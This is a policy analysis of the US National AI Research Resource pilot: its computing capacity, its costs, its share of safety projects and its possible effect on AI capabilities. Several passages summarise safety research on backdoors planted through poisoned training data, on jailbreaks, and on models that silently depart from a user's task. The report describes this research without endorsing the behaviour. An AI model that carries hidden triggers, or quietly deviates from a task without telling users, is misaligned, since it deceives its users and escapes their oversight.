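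The largest training runs are harder to compare because companies seldom disclose their size. When Epoch AI launched its database of data centres, it projected that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100s if past trends continued (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). That projection is more than a thousand times the number on the pilot's list.

The gap is also growing. In 2024, CSET cited reports that Meta and Microsoft had each bought more than 150,000 H100s, about 30 to 40 times the pilot's total at the time. Since August 2024, the size of the largest data centre has doubled about every seven months. Public machines usually take years to plan, fund and build, so even a large purchase can look small by the time researchers can use it.

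### The money

The NAIRR Task Force's plan would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. Anthropic alone had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. The whole plan would cost about 15% of that quarter's revenue.

Anthropic took in slightly more than $7 million every hour of that quarter. NSF is spending $7 million a year on the NAIRR Operations Center, and none of that money can buy computing for researchers.

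Capital spending is a closer comparison than revenue, which also has to cover salaries and other bills. Epoch AI says spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year. The Task Force's plan would add about 0.04% to that.

Horizon's cost gives a rough idea of what the Task Force's money could buy. NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* puts the total cost of Horizon's facility at $457 million. At the same price per unit of computing, each $750 million round of equipment in the Task Force's plan would buy about 16,000 H100s' worth of AI computing, or 1.5% of Colossus 2. The money would buy more if it were spent only on GPUs, since the Horizon budget also covers ordinary processors, data storage and public education, or if it were spent on newer chips. But at the recent rate of growth, the largest company data centre would become about eleven times bigger in the two years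 between rounds.

Closing the gap would therefore take far more money than anyone in Congress has proposed for NAIRR. Even a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the number of GPUs Anthropic suggested in 2022, would be less than a tenth the size of Colossus 2. When the pilot opened, Neil Thompson, who studies the economics of computing at MIT, told TIME that it was an important first step but "not going to be enough to meet the demand" for research in the public interest.

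### What researchers can do with it

The pilot's computing can support much more research if researchers don't try to build their own frontier models, and many don't need to. Gil and Jha (2024), in *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources*, found that most academic AI projects need a small or medium amount of computing, partly because students do much of the work in pieces they can publish. The workshop participants' list of typical projects includes analysing models trained by others, adapting or compressing them, and testing how they respond to different inputs.

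These tasks take far less computing than training a large model from scratch. Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. Suppose a team wants to study how an open model with 400 billion parameters responds to 100 million tokens of text. That takes 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^8, or 8 × 10^19 FLOP. Even if the chips run at a tenth of their peak speed, the job needs about 220 H100-hours. The team would need at least ten chips at once to hold the model in memory, but for less than a day.

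Adapting a model is similar. Training an open model with 70 billion parameters on another 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 30 H100-hours at 40% of peak speed. The team again needs several servers to have enough memory, and it will probably repeat the experiment many times with different settings.

The requests the pilot presents as good examples are on this scale. In *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, Michael and Middelkoop (2025) show applicants a request for 50,000 GPU-hours, plus 25,000 hours on a different kind of AI chip, for about 200 training runs. The GPU-hours equal about six GPUs running all year. Another request is for $16,000 of access to an OpenAI model to answer questions on a public data website with around a million users a month.

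These amounts are small, but they can make a big difference to a research group. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time.

A larger project can train a small model from scratch. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text would take about two days on all of Vista, or several weeks on a few dozen of its chips. This would let researchers study how a model's behaviour develops during training, which they can't do with a finished model.

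This work depends on access to the machines as well as their speed. Gil and Jha report that AI researchers often prefer their own, smaller computers to national ones because the smaller ones are always available. AI conferences have strict deadlines, which a team may miss while its job waits in a supercomputer's queue. Researchers also find it especially hard to estimate how much computing an exploratory project will need. Some professors get around the shortage by taking part-time jobs in industry, where they may have access to thousands of GPUs but can't always publish what they find.

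Researchers can't train a frontier model with the computing NAIRR provides. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, according to Allen and Taufer, and Epoch AI found none from universities. If NSF gave all of Vista to one team and its chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, the team would need nearly three years to train a model like GPT-4. Colossus 2 could do the same computation in about 13 hours.

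## How much has the pilot done for safety research?

The NAIRR pilot has given computing time to studies of how AI models leak private text, how compression makes them less reliable, and how attacks on them succeed. One of these studies would have taken a typical university group almost six years on its own chips. But in a sample of 23 pilot projects, only three were mainly about the safety of AI systems, and NSF made nearly all of its awards after it stopped prioritizing safety. Safety researchers also need access to companies' models and money for salaries. The pilot offers limited access to models and pays no salaries.

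### The first call, in 2024

NSF aimed the pilot's first call for proposals at "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". In its instructions to applicants, the NAIRR Pilot gave five examples of suitable research:

- testing and validating AI systems
- making models more accurate and reliable while controlling bias
- making models easier to interpret and better at protecting privacy
- making models harder to attack
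- checking that a model fits society's values and obeys safety guarantees

Work on values and safety guarantees is close to alignment research. Accuracy and reliability are much broader topics, since almost every machine learning project tries to make a model more accurate. NSF also said it might "secondarily" consider projects in healthcare, the environment, education and other areas.

More than 150 teams applied by the 1 March 2024 deadline, according to slides by the director of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure (Antypas, 2024, *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through the National AI Research Resource*). In May NSF announced 35 awards, so fewer than one in four applicants got computing time.

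The Department of Energy opened its announcement with deepfake detection and AI safety, and said some projects would study the security of language models. But the same round included a project to map permafrost damage using satellite images, a foundation model for aquatic sciences and a system to identify farm pests. Argonne National Laboratory hosted three of the 35 projects, and all three were about using AI in science.

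One likely reason for the mixture is that more people want to use AI than to study it. Early in 2024, NSF asked prospective users what they would do with the resource. Of the answers, 29% were about applying AI to a particular field and 22% were about AI research of any kind. Another third were about teaching or learning about AI, and 12% were about developing products.

### How many projects study safety?

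Project titles are unreliable because anyone applying to a programme for trustworthy AI has a reason to put "trustworthy" in the title. The count below therefore uses a narrow rule, under which a project counts as safety research if its main question is how an AI system fails or how people can attack, understand or control it.

A wider rule also counts work on privacy and fairness. It follows *Trust Issues*, a Federation of American Scientists analysis of NSF grants, which treated interpretability, robustness, privacy and fairness as parts of "trustworthy AI". Neither rule counts projects that only use AI to study something else.

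Several first-round awards are hard to classify. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects* describes one called "Building Reliable and Secure AI Surrogates". A surrogate is a fast model that replaces the slowest part of a scientific simulation. The project's stated purpose is to run simulations faster, so it counts under neither rule, even though its title mentions reliability and security.

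Another Argonne project tests federated learning, in which several institutions train a model together without sharing their data. It counts under the wider rule, and so does a project to protect patient data, which Vanderbilt University announced in *Novel approach to safeguard patient data included among NSF-led National AI Research* (2024). Both projects protect the people whose data is used, but neither is mainly about whether the finished model behaves safely.

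A third kind of case is "Trustworthy QA: Enhancing Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models", a project whose award was announced by Virginia Tech (2024). The project responds to worries about false answers from AI systems. Judging by its title, it also aims to improve reasoning, which would make a model more capable at almost everything. The project is not in the sample, but it shows how much a count of safety projects can depend on whether one classifies them by motive or method.

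The table covers only a sample of the pilot's projects: nine first-round projects that universities, laboratories or agencies described in enough detail to classify, four that NSF highlighted in April 2025, and twelve that the pilot featured on its website in spring 2026.

| Sample | Projects | Safety, narrow rule | Safety, wider rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, 2024 | 9 of 35 | 2 | 4 |
| NSF's highlights, April 2025 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
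| Featured on the website, spring 2026 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Two projects appear in both of the first two samples, which leaves 23. Three of the 23, or 13%, count under the narrow rule:

- a University of Utah study of compressed language models
- a University of Washington study of hidden "backdoors" in models
- a study of attacks on AI models that write computer code, described in the University of Louisiana at Lafayette's *Congratulations to Dr. Xiali Hei and her post-doc fellow Md Imran Hossen* (2024)

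Five of the 23, or 22%, count under the wider rule.

These percentages are rough. The 23 projects aren't a random sample, because universities and NSF chose which projects to publicise. Even if the sample were random, the true share under the narrow rule could be anywhere from about 3% to a third, or about 25 to 270 of the more than 800 research projects NSF had reported by September 2026.

The projects that the pilot features also change. Its home page featured the Louisiana and Washington security projects on 20 March 2026, according to a copy saved in Longterm Wiki's *NSF National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*. About a month later, the NAIRR Pilot's *Current Opportunities* featured stories on farm robots, cervical cancer treatment, metal alloys and solar weather, and none on AI safety. NSF may have preferred results that are easy to explain to the public.

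For comparison, the Federation of American Scientists estimated from a random sample of grants made between 2018 and 2022 that 10-15% of the AI money from NSF's computing directorate went to trustworthy AI. Robustness received the most, about 6%. That estimate uses the wider rule and counts money, while the sample above counts projects, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Still, there is little sign that the pilot concentrates on safety much more than NSF's ordinary grants did.

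### Chip-hours

Counting projects treats a small test and a very large experiment as equal. These are some of the allocations with published sizes:

| Project | GPU-hours | Safety, narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hubble, on memorisation in language models | 200,000 | Yes |
| New York University, vision models | 50,000 | Not classified |
| University of Utah, compressed language models | 20,000 | Yes |
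| Florida Atlantic University, defences for vision-language models | 10,000 | Yes |

The hours are on different chips, so they are only roughly comparable. The Utah group and NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, used the Delta supercomputer in Illinois, as did most of the first-round projects on NSF-funded machines, according to NCSA, the centre that runs Delta.

Hubble used ten times as many hours as the Utah study. A few projects this large could make safety's share of computing quite different from its share of projects.

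All of these allocations are small compared with demand. By early 2025 researchers had requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours, according to *One Year In* by OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software and is one of the pilot's partners. Hubble's 200,000 hours would be 0.2% of that total. Some applicants probably asked for more than they needed, but the pilot clearly can't supply anything close to what researchers want.

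### How the aims changed

NSF has always included some version of safety among the pilot's aims, but both the wording and the priority have changed.

| Date | Aim related to safety | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024, first call | "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" | The main theme |
| May 2024, second call | Research on AI safety, reliability, security and privacy | One of five subject areas, alongside a separate list of general methods |
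| April 2025, national goals | "Advance public trust in AI" | One of four goals |
| January 2026, focus areas | "AI interpretability, security and trust" | Shares one of six areas with AI for scientific discovery |
| September 2026, programme goals | "AI interpretability, security and trust" | One of four goals |

The biggest practical change was a new call in May 2024, a few months after the pilot opened, for 12-month projects in any of the pilot's focus areas (University of Rhode Island, *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research*, 2024). The first area listed was "AI methods that enable scientific discovery". Safety remained on a separate list of subjects, which also included cancer treatment, farming and power grids, manufacturing, and the environment, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility.

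A safety project therefore no longer had an advantage over one on crops or cancer. NSF had approved 350 projects by April 2025 (Antypas, 2025, *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*). Only the first 35 came from the call that prioritized safety, and they make up about 4% of the research projects NSF had reported by September 2026.

The wording of one goal also changed, from "Advance trustworthy AI" in NSF's April 2024 slides to advancing "public trust" in AI a year later. These aims differ because advertising can increase people's trust in a system without the better testing that could make it more trustworthy.

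NSF's September 2025 call for bids was about running the service, so it did little to direct the pilot towards or away from safety.

The current goals, as Bruch lists them, are more specific and include interpretability and security. Both are central to safety research, and a reviewer can recognise projects on them more easily than projects on "trustworthy AI" in general.

The word "safety" no longer appears in the January 2026 focus areas or the September 2026 goals, and bias and society's values are gone too. A project on how to keep control of an AI system that resists instructions could still qualify under "trust", depending on the reviewers.

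Safety also had a place at the pilot's March 2026 annual meeting, where one of the six tracks for project talks was "Engineering, Safety, and Trustworthy AI", according to NAIRR's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Annual Meeting*. Safety shared that track with engineering, while health, the physical sciences and foundation model development each had their own.

### Hubble: what do language models memorise?

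Language models sometimes memorise parts of their training text and can repeat a copyrighted passage or someone's personal details word for word. Outsiders find this hard to study in commercial models because they rarely know which texts a company used or how often each one appeared.

In *Hubble* (2025), a team from the University of Southern California and the Max Planck Institute solved this problem by training its own models. For each standard model, the team trained a second one in the same way but added chosen texts to its training data a known number of times. These texts included book passages, biographies and AI test questions. If only the second model can recite a passage, that model must have learned it from the added text.

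The main set has eight models, with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The team found that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the training data. For example, a model is more likely to memorise a password that appears once in a small training set than one that appears once in a large set.

In six more models, the team added the texts at different stages of training. The models tended to forget sensitive text that appeared early and was not repeated. The team therefore suggests that developers dilute sensitive text in a larger body of data and put it near the start of training.

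The work took 200,000 GPU-hours on a cluster of 64 A100 chips, equivalent to running the whole cluster for 130 days. This is consistent with the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, by which an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens needs 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 50,000 hours on an A100 at 40% of its peak speed. At that rate, the largest pair of models would account for about half of the total.

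The project is a good example of research that the pilot made possible. In the 2024 survey of academic computing that Allen and Taufer cite, a typical researcher could use about four GPUs at a time. On four A100s, 200,000 GPU-hours of work would take nearly six years.

Other researchers can use the models to test methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, or for making a model forget that text. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, provided more than 100 terabytes of storage so that the team could give the models away. *Science* featured the project in April 2026, which shows interest in the work but not that any AI company has changed how it trains its models.

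Hubble ran on NVIDIA's DGX Cloud, which Dahan and colleagues list as paused, so a team planning similar work now would probably need a public machine. The number of hours Hubble used would take up about 8% of what the pilot can allocate in a year on its two Illinois supercomputers.

### Compressed models and hidden backdoors

The Utah project studies whether a language model remains safe after compression, which makes the model small enough to run on a laptop or phone. Local models are useful where internet access is poor or the data is too sensitive to send to a company. But compression changes or removes some of the numbers a model has learned, which could damage the model in ways that ordinary accuracy tests miss.

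Vivek Srikumar's group received 20,000 hours on Delta to compare several compression methods for accuracy, robustness and bias, according to the University of Utah. NCSA reports that his students later moved to DeltaAI, the newer machine at the same centre.

In *Beyond Perplexity* (2024), Xu, Gupta and colleagues, including Srikumar, found that a compressed model can produce less toxic text and still show more bias in other tasks. Quantization, which stores each of a model's numbers less precisely, mostly left its biases unchanged, while pruning, which removes some of the numbers, worsened them much faster. Developers can use this finding immediately, for example by choosing quantization and testing for bias after compression.

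With four GPUs of its own, the Utah group would have needed about seven months to do 20,000 GPU-hours of work. The pilot probably made this study faster and larger, but the group might have done a version of it without the pilot.

The University of Washington project that NSF highlighted, led by Jeff Bilmes, is about backdoors. An attacker can create a backdoor by adding doctored examples to a model's training data. The model then behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Developers who collect training data from the internet may not notice the doctored examples.

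Bilmes and his colleagues tested a leading method for removing backdoors from models that match images with text. They found that it worked less well on models trained with stronger objectives, and these models were also better at recognising images. This is a concern for safety because the models people most want to use may be the hardest to rid of backdoors. But the team had already presented a version of this finding in 2023, before the pilot opened, so the pilot could have contributed only to the later work.

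### The newest safety projects

The pilot has continued to support safety research under the current goals. In February 2026, Ahmed Imteaj's group at Florida Atlantic University received 10,000 H100 GPU-hours at Purdue University (Nussbaum, 2026, *Dr. Ahmed Imteaj Awarded NSF NAIRR Pilot Grant to Advance Safer AI*). The university valued them at about $50,000, or $5 an hour.

The project aims to make models that work with both images and text more resistant to jailbreaks, in which a user manipulates a model into ignoring its safety rules. It also aims to stop the models from describing things that aren't in an image. Imteaj says researchers usually treat these problems separately, so a fix for one can make the other worse or weaken the model's reasoning. His group plans to attack its own models, find their weaknesses and retrain them. The award announcement described plans, so it gave no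 results.

Two papers from later in 2026 also credit the pilot. *NeuronGuard* (2026) presents a way to make safety training more robust by redistributing the signals behind it within a model, so that an attacker can't easily remove it by disabling a few neurons. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) argues that alignment training can cause a model to depart from a user's task without telling them. If that is right, some methods meant to make models safer also make them less reliable, and testing this outside the companies is valuable.

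The pilot was rarely the only supporter of such work. The *Emergent Unfaithfulness* team also had funding from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Hubble also had an NSF grant, a gift from an Amazon-supported research centre, and help from NVIDIA's engineers. The pilot supplied an essential part of these projects, but other supporters provided much of the rest.

NSF can count awards, students and states more easily than it can tell whether anyone uses the findings. Antypas acknowledged in 2025 that a full NAIRR would need longer-term assessments. Without them, the case for the pilot's safety work rests mainly on individual examples like Hubble.

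### Is computing the main obstacle?

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues studied the gap between universities and companies in AI research in general. They found that purely academic teams had become less common in research that needs a lot of computing, especially on foundation models, the large models that people adapt for many tasks. Academics were increasingly working with open models that companies had already trained.

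The team expected this to leave influential models with less outside scrutiny. This is the main worry for safety, since a company has obvious reasons not to look for or publish the worst flaws in its own products. The study shows that academics lost ground as the computing gap grew, but not how much of that change the gap caused. Companies also hired many leading researchers during the same period.

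Musser and colleagues at CSET surveyed more than 400 AI researchers for their report *"The Main Resource is the Human"* (2023). Most of the academics did not name computing as their main limit. Researchers more often named talent, both as the reason projects succeed and as what they would spend extra money on.

The two findings are compatible. Researchers tend to choose questions they can answer with the machines they have, so a professor who gave up on training large models years ago may truthfully say that computing isn't a problem. Surveys of this kind are therefore better evidence about current projects than abandoned ones. The work of Besiroglu and colleagues is more informative about the abandoned projects, while Musser's survey better supports the claim that most academics could do useful work without a supercomputer.

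The survey is also a few years old, and models have become much larger since. In the 2024 survey of academic computing, 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud services. Khandelwal and colleagues, who ran that survey for *$100K or 100 Days*, also tested small clusters and estimated that four good GPUs could train a model with 1 billion parameters in 18 days. So academics can train small models, but something like Hubble is far out of reach. Even at $1 an hour, a fifth of the rate in the Florida example, its 200,000 hours would cost $200,000.

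When NSF asked prospective NAIRR users about their difficulties, one said their group had barely enough computing "to train the smallest models", and another said computing was the only thing they lacked. Others wanted data in consistent formats, or advice on which methods to use. One group was just starting to use AI and needed "a lot of guidance". People who answer such a request have some interest in free computing, so their answers probably overstate how often a lack of computing is the main obstacle.

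These surveys cover AI researchers in general, and safety projects differ widely in how much computing they need. Extra chips cut the wait from months to weeks for a project the size of the Utah or Florida study. A lack of chips rules out only projects like Hubble, which trains many models from scratch to compare them.

### Chips, models, internals and people

The pilot does best at supplying chips. By April 2025 it had approved 350 of more than 600 project requests, a much higher rate than in the first round. It provides enough computing power for most of the safety projects described here, but far too little to train a frontier model. Antypas noted that the largest awards came through companies and the Department of Energy, so the biggest safety experiments may depend on donations that a company can pause.

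The pilot is weaker at providing access to frontier models. It offers some access to commercial models, but the companies decide what kinds of research that access is for.

The pilot can also be too slow for outside testers, who reported in 2026 that they lacked time and access to models as well as computing. They may have days or weeks to examine a model before its release, but an ordinary application to the pilot can take more than three months. Start-up projects are a faster option for small tests.

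Researchers who study a model's internals need access to its weights and activations as well as its answers. The pilot provides this fairly well for open models, because a team can download one and run it on the pilot's machines. NSF also funds the National Deep Inference Fabric, which is meant to extend this kind of access to models with a trillion parameters. Neither provides this access to closed models unless the developer agrees.

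The pilot helps least with paying staff. Its users have their own funding, which comes from 11 federal agencies as well as foundations and non-profits. A safety researcher without a grant can get 10,000 hours on a supercomputer but may have no money to hire someone to write the code.

The pilot does help to train people. Graduate students make up most of its active users, and by March 2026 it had made 67 awards for classroom teaching. Technical support also matters. The Hubble team thanked staff at the San Diego Supercomputer Center and NVIDIA for keeping its system running, and people at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, for advice on training software.

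Many smaller universities lack such staff, which may partly explain why large ones use the pilot most. In its first year, 69% of requests came from the universities with the most research activity, 22% from other universities and colleges, and 5% from non-profits. Independent safety organisations, many of them non-profits, can apply, but they can have received only a small part of the computing so far.

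## Does the spending speed up AI capabilities?

Public money for AI research probably speeds up capabilities somewhat, mostly through the ideas and people that AI companies take from universities. University teams can't train general-purpose models that compete with the companies' own. Whether that speedup is worth accepting depends on how much safety research the same money pays for, and on whether one worries more about safety falling behind capabilities or about dangerous systems arriving too soon.

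### Models that universities train themselves

Universities had fallen behind in training large models well before the NAIRR pilot began. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 650 notable AI models, focusing on those in the top quarter for computing power used at the time. University laboratories built about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s, but only about 10% in the early 2020s. Universities working alone produced one of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters that came out in 2022.

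Access to a national laboratory didn't close the computing gap between academia and industry. The largest self-supervised model (one that learns from unlabelled data) from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, a model of proteins. The team used supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and trained the model with less than 1% of the computing used for industry's largest.

A university could use public computing to build a specialised model that is dangerous in one field, even though it couldn't build a rival to ChatGPT. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. That is about 70 hours on one H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, a tiny request by the pilot's standards. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar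 tools for biological design could help someone develop a bioweapon.

### Methods that companies adopt

Universities have more influence on general-purpose models through the methods they publish. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 methods that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.) Companies developed most of the methods, but seven came from universities, including four in the United States.

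Barnett also estimated how much computing the original experiments took. The table converts his estimates into hours on one H100 at 40% of its peak speed.

| Academic method | Country | What it does | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialization | US | Divides work more efficiently inside a GPU | Negligible |
| Byte-pair encoding | UK | Splits text into common fragments | 6 |
| AdamW | Germany | Adjusts a model's parameters during training | 12 |
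| RMSNorm | UK | Keeps the numbers inside a model in a stable range | 95 |
| FlashAttention | US | Speeds up the comparison of tokens | 430 |
| Context parallelism | US | Spreads long texts across many chips | 670 |
| Annealing on high-quality data | US | Ends training on the best text | 87,000 |

FlashAttention is a well-documented case of federal money contributing to a company's model. A language model uses "attention" to compare each token with the others in a text, so doubling the text's length roughly quadruples the comparisons. A GPU would normally write the whole table of comparisons to its main memory and read it back, which can take longer than the arithmetic. In *FlashAttention* (2022), Tri Dao and four colleagues showed how to process the table in small blocks that fit in the GPU's fastest memory.

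The new method gives the same answer as standard attention, but its memory use grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Training a small version of GPT-2 on eight A100 chips took 2.7 days with the new method, compared with 9.5 days with one widely used program and 4.7 days with a faster one. A later survey, *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), puts the typical speed-up over standard attention at two to three times.

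Dao's team thanked the National Institutes of Health, NSF, the Army Research Laboratory, the Office of Naval Research and a Defense Department fellowship programme. It also thanked about 20 companies, including Intel, Microsoft and Google, so it is hard to say how much of the work depended on federal money. Industry might have found something similar anyway. Markus Rabe and Charles Staats at Google had published a related way to save memory about five months earlier, and Dao's team thanked them for discussing it.

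Direct preference optimization is a second example. Developers often make a model more helpful and less harmful by asking people which of two answers is better. The older approach trains a second model to predict these choices, then uses reinforcement learning to make the first model score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to skip both steps. It gives each answer the score

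β × log(π / π_ref)

where π is the probability that the new model gives the answer, π_ref is the probability that the original model gives it, and β controls how far the new model can move from the original. Training raises the scores of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. In a comparison of summaries, people preferred the new method's output to that of the older approach 58% of the time.

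An Office of Naval Research grant, Stanford funds and a private fellowship funded this project, and a Stanford research centre supplied some of the computing. Meta later used the method to refine Llama 3.

These cases show that publicly funded research can improve companies' models, but neither project needed NAIRR. FlashAttention's reported experiments would have taken about two weeks on four A100s, the number of chips a typical academic can use. Grants that pay researchers probably mattered more than shared computers would have. Allen and Taufer point out that academics have often responded to limited resources by developing ideas that "later scale".

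Public computing could matter more for larger experiments. The work on context parallelism took few operations in total, but it needed hardware about as fast as 400 H100s. The work on high-quality data took somewhat more computing than Hubble, the pilot's large study of memorisation.

The computing needed for such experiments is also growing. Barnett found that it rose by a factor of about 2.5 a year among methods that needed a significant amount. If the trends continue, a typical new method in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s, or half the pilot's government machines. A much larger NAIRR could then let universities continue pre-training research they would otherwise have to leave to companies. That would help capabilities more than the present pilot does.

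Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments, closed models and the later stages of training. Even so, about half of the 36 methods would have been possible on eight H100s. A shortage of computing power at universities therefore does little to hold back capabilities research, and relieving it may speed up that research less than one would expect.

### Do the biggest advances need the biggest computers?

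Researchers often measure progress in AI methods by how much less computing a model needs to reach the same performance. By one influential estimate, language models became 22,000 times more efficient in this sense between 2012 and 2023. If most of that gain came from many small ideas, extra university research could speed up progress a good deal.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed individual improvements from small models to see how much each one helped, then tested how some of the gains changed with scale. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed for training by less than a factor of two, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

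The team extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023 and could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. Two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both save a larger proportion of computing in larger training runs, and both came from company researchers.

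This suggests that the largest companies gain most from new methods and that universities have contributed a small part of the total. But the team's own models had at most 29 million parameters, so the result depends on extrapolating to much larger models.

A university could also have supplied the computing needed to invent the transformer. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the original paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 28 hours on an H100. Recognising such an idea is harder, because a method that becomes valuable at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which methods that depend on scale made smaller models worse, while a combination of methods that work at any scale cut the computing needed by a factor of up to 3.5.

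Sanderson and colleagues class FlashAttention as a method that works at any scale. University researchers are more likely to discover such improvements because they can see the benefit on a few chips. FlashAttention saves time by moving less data, but it performs slightly more operations than the standard method, so its main benefit doesn't show up in the usual measure of efficiency, which counts operations.

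Patel and Han (2026) argue in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that such work matters mainly because it makes it possible to use more computing power. If they are right, academic methods have helped companies more than the efficiency estimates suggest.

Patel and Han also compared model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12, while better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They used at most 10^19 FLOP per run, however, and think data quality may matter less for large models. If it does matter at the frontier, a public dataset from a university could speed up capabilities more than a new algorithm. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cautions that estimates of software progress can change by nearly a factor of ten when some of their assumptions change.

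### Graduates and company budgets

Companies also hire the people who do this research. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2024* found that about 71% of new AI PhD graduates in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022, up from 41% in 2011. Besiroglu and colleagues found that collaborations between universities and companies had produced about 20% of large models since 2012, and they describe these collaborations as a common way for academics to move into industry.

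NAIRR doesn't pay salaries, so it probably changes what students learn more than how many of them graduate. A student who has used hundreds of chips at once is more useful to both a company's capabilities team and its safety team. The effect on safety depends partly on which team is hiring, and public funders have little control over that.

Public research money could also encourage companies to spend more of their own, or it could replace money they would have spent anyway. Economists have found evidence of both in other fields. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2025) used changes in defence spending to estimate that a 10% increase in government-funded research raises privately funded research by 5% to 6%. *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D* (Wallsten, 2000) found that federal grants to small businesses displaced the firms'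 own research spending dollar for dollar.

Neither result transfers easily to NAIRR, which mainly gives computing to universities. AI companies' budgets are also so large that even the full programme would be unlikely to change them much. If it did encourage companies to spend more, most of the extra money would probably go to capabilities, because that is what they sell.

### Publicly funded open models

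The most direct public spending on capabilities in the United States may be an award outside NAIRR. In August 2025, NSF and NVIDIA gave the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, $152 million to develop open models for scientists, with $75 million from NSF and $77 million from NVIDIA. NSF's share is more than twice the award for the NAIRR Operations Center. The project will last five years, according to Peddie's *Allen Institute to lead $152 million NSF open AI model program*.

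The stated aims are to advance scientific discovery and maintain American leadership in AI-powered research. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) reports that systems with NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chips came online in May 2026. In late November, Ai2 released more tools and models, including AI agents for scientific and web research.

Many companies release a finished model but not the data behind it. Ai2 publishes the training data and methods as well, and its *Olmo 3* advertises "full traceability back to training data" for its main family of models. Safety researchers can use this to check whether a model learned a dangerous fact or a private detail from a particular text.

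The same openness helps people build better models. Patel and Han, for example, used the design of Ai2's OLMo 2 for their 2025 model, partly because Ai2 had published the best settings for small-scale experiments. A small developer can start with a complete recipe and avoid much trial and error.

A leading company has less to gain because it already has stronger models and its own methods, though it can still borrow a useful idea. The award therefore probably does more to spread existing capabilities than to advance the frontier. That is more reassuring to people who mainly fear the most powerful systems than to those who fear misuse by many people.

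### Cheaper computing in a race between developers

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study whether cheaper computing makes AI safer. In the model, developers race to build a powerful system, and each divides the computing it buys between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning, but neglecting safety makes a disaster more likely, and a disaster hurts every developer.

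Two equations describe what the computing produces:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is performance, and X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing a developer uses for performance and for safety. A and B measure how productive the two kinds of work are, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly their results grow with more computing. The exponent θ determines how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. The odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster are s, so s = 9 means 9 to 1, or a 10% chance of disaster.

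Suppose a fall in prices lets a developer double both kinds of computing. Let α be 0.4 and β be 0.6, and let θ be 1, so a 1% rise in performance cancels out a 1% gain from safety work.

- The results of safety work grow by a factor of 2^0.4, or about 1.32.
- Performance grows by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.52.
- Safety relative to performance changes by a factor of 1.32 ÷ 1.52, or about 0.87.

Safety relative to performance therefore falls by about 13%. If the odds of avoiding disaster started at 9 to 1, the chance of disaster would rise from 10% to about 11.3%. With the exponents swapped, that ratio would instead rise by about 15%, and the chance of disaster would fall from 10% to about 8.8%.

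In the full model, developers can also change how they divide their computing, but the result is similar. When competing developers are identical, cheaper computing raises safety only if α is greater than θ × β. When θ is 1, this means that safety work must have higher returns to scale than performance work. Jensen and colleagues tested this result by solving the model for many sets of numbers, but did not prove it mathematically.

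These exponents are uncertain. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that there is far less research on how safety improves with computing than on how performance does. The answer is also sensitive to θ. If θ were 0.5 in the first example, doubling the computing would raise safety by 7%.

The model describes rival developers, so it applies only partly to university grants. A university group studying interpretability isn't racing to release a product, and NAIRR doesn't lower the price that companies pay for chips. Jensen and colleagues note that someone who cares only about safety wouldn't face the same pressures.

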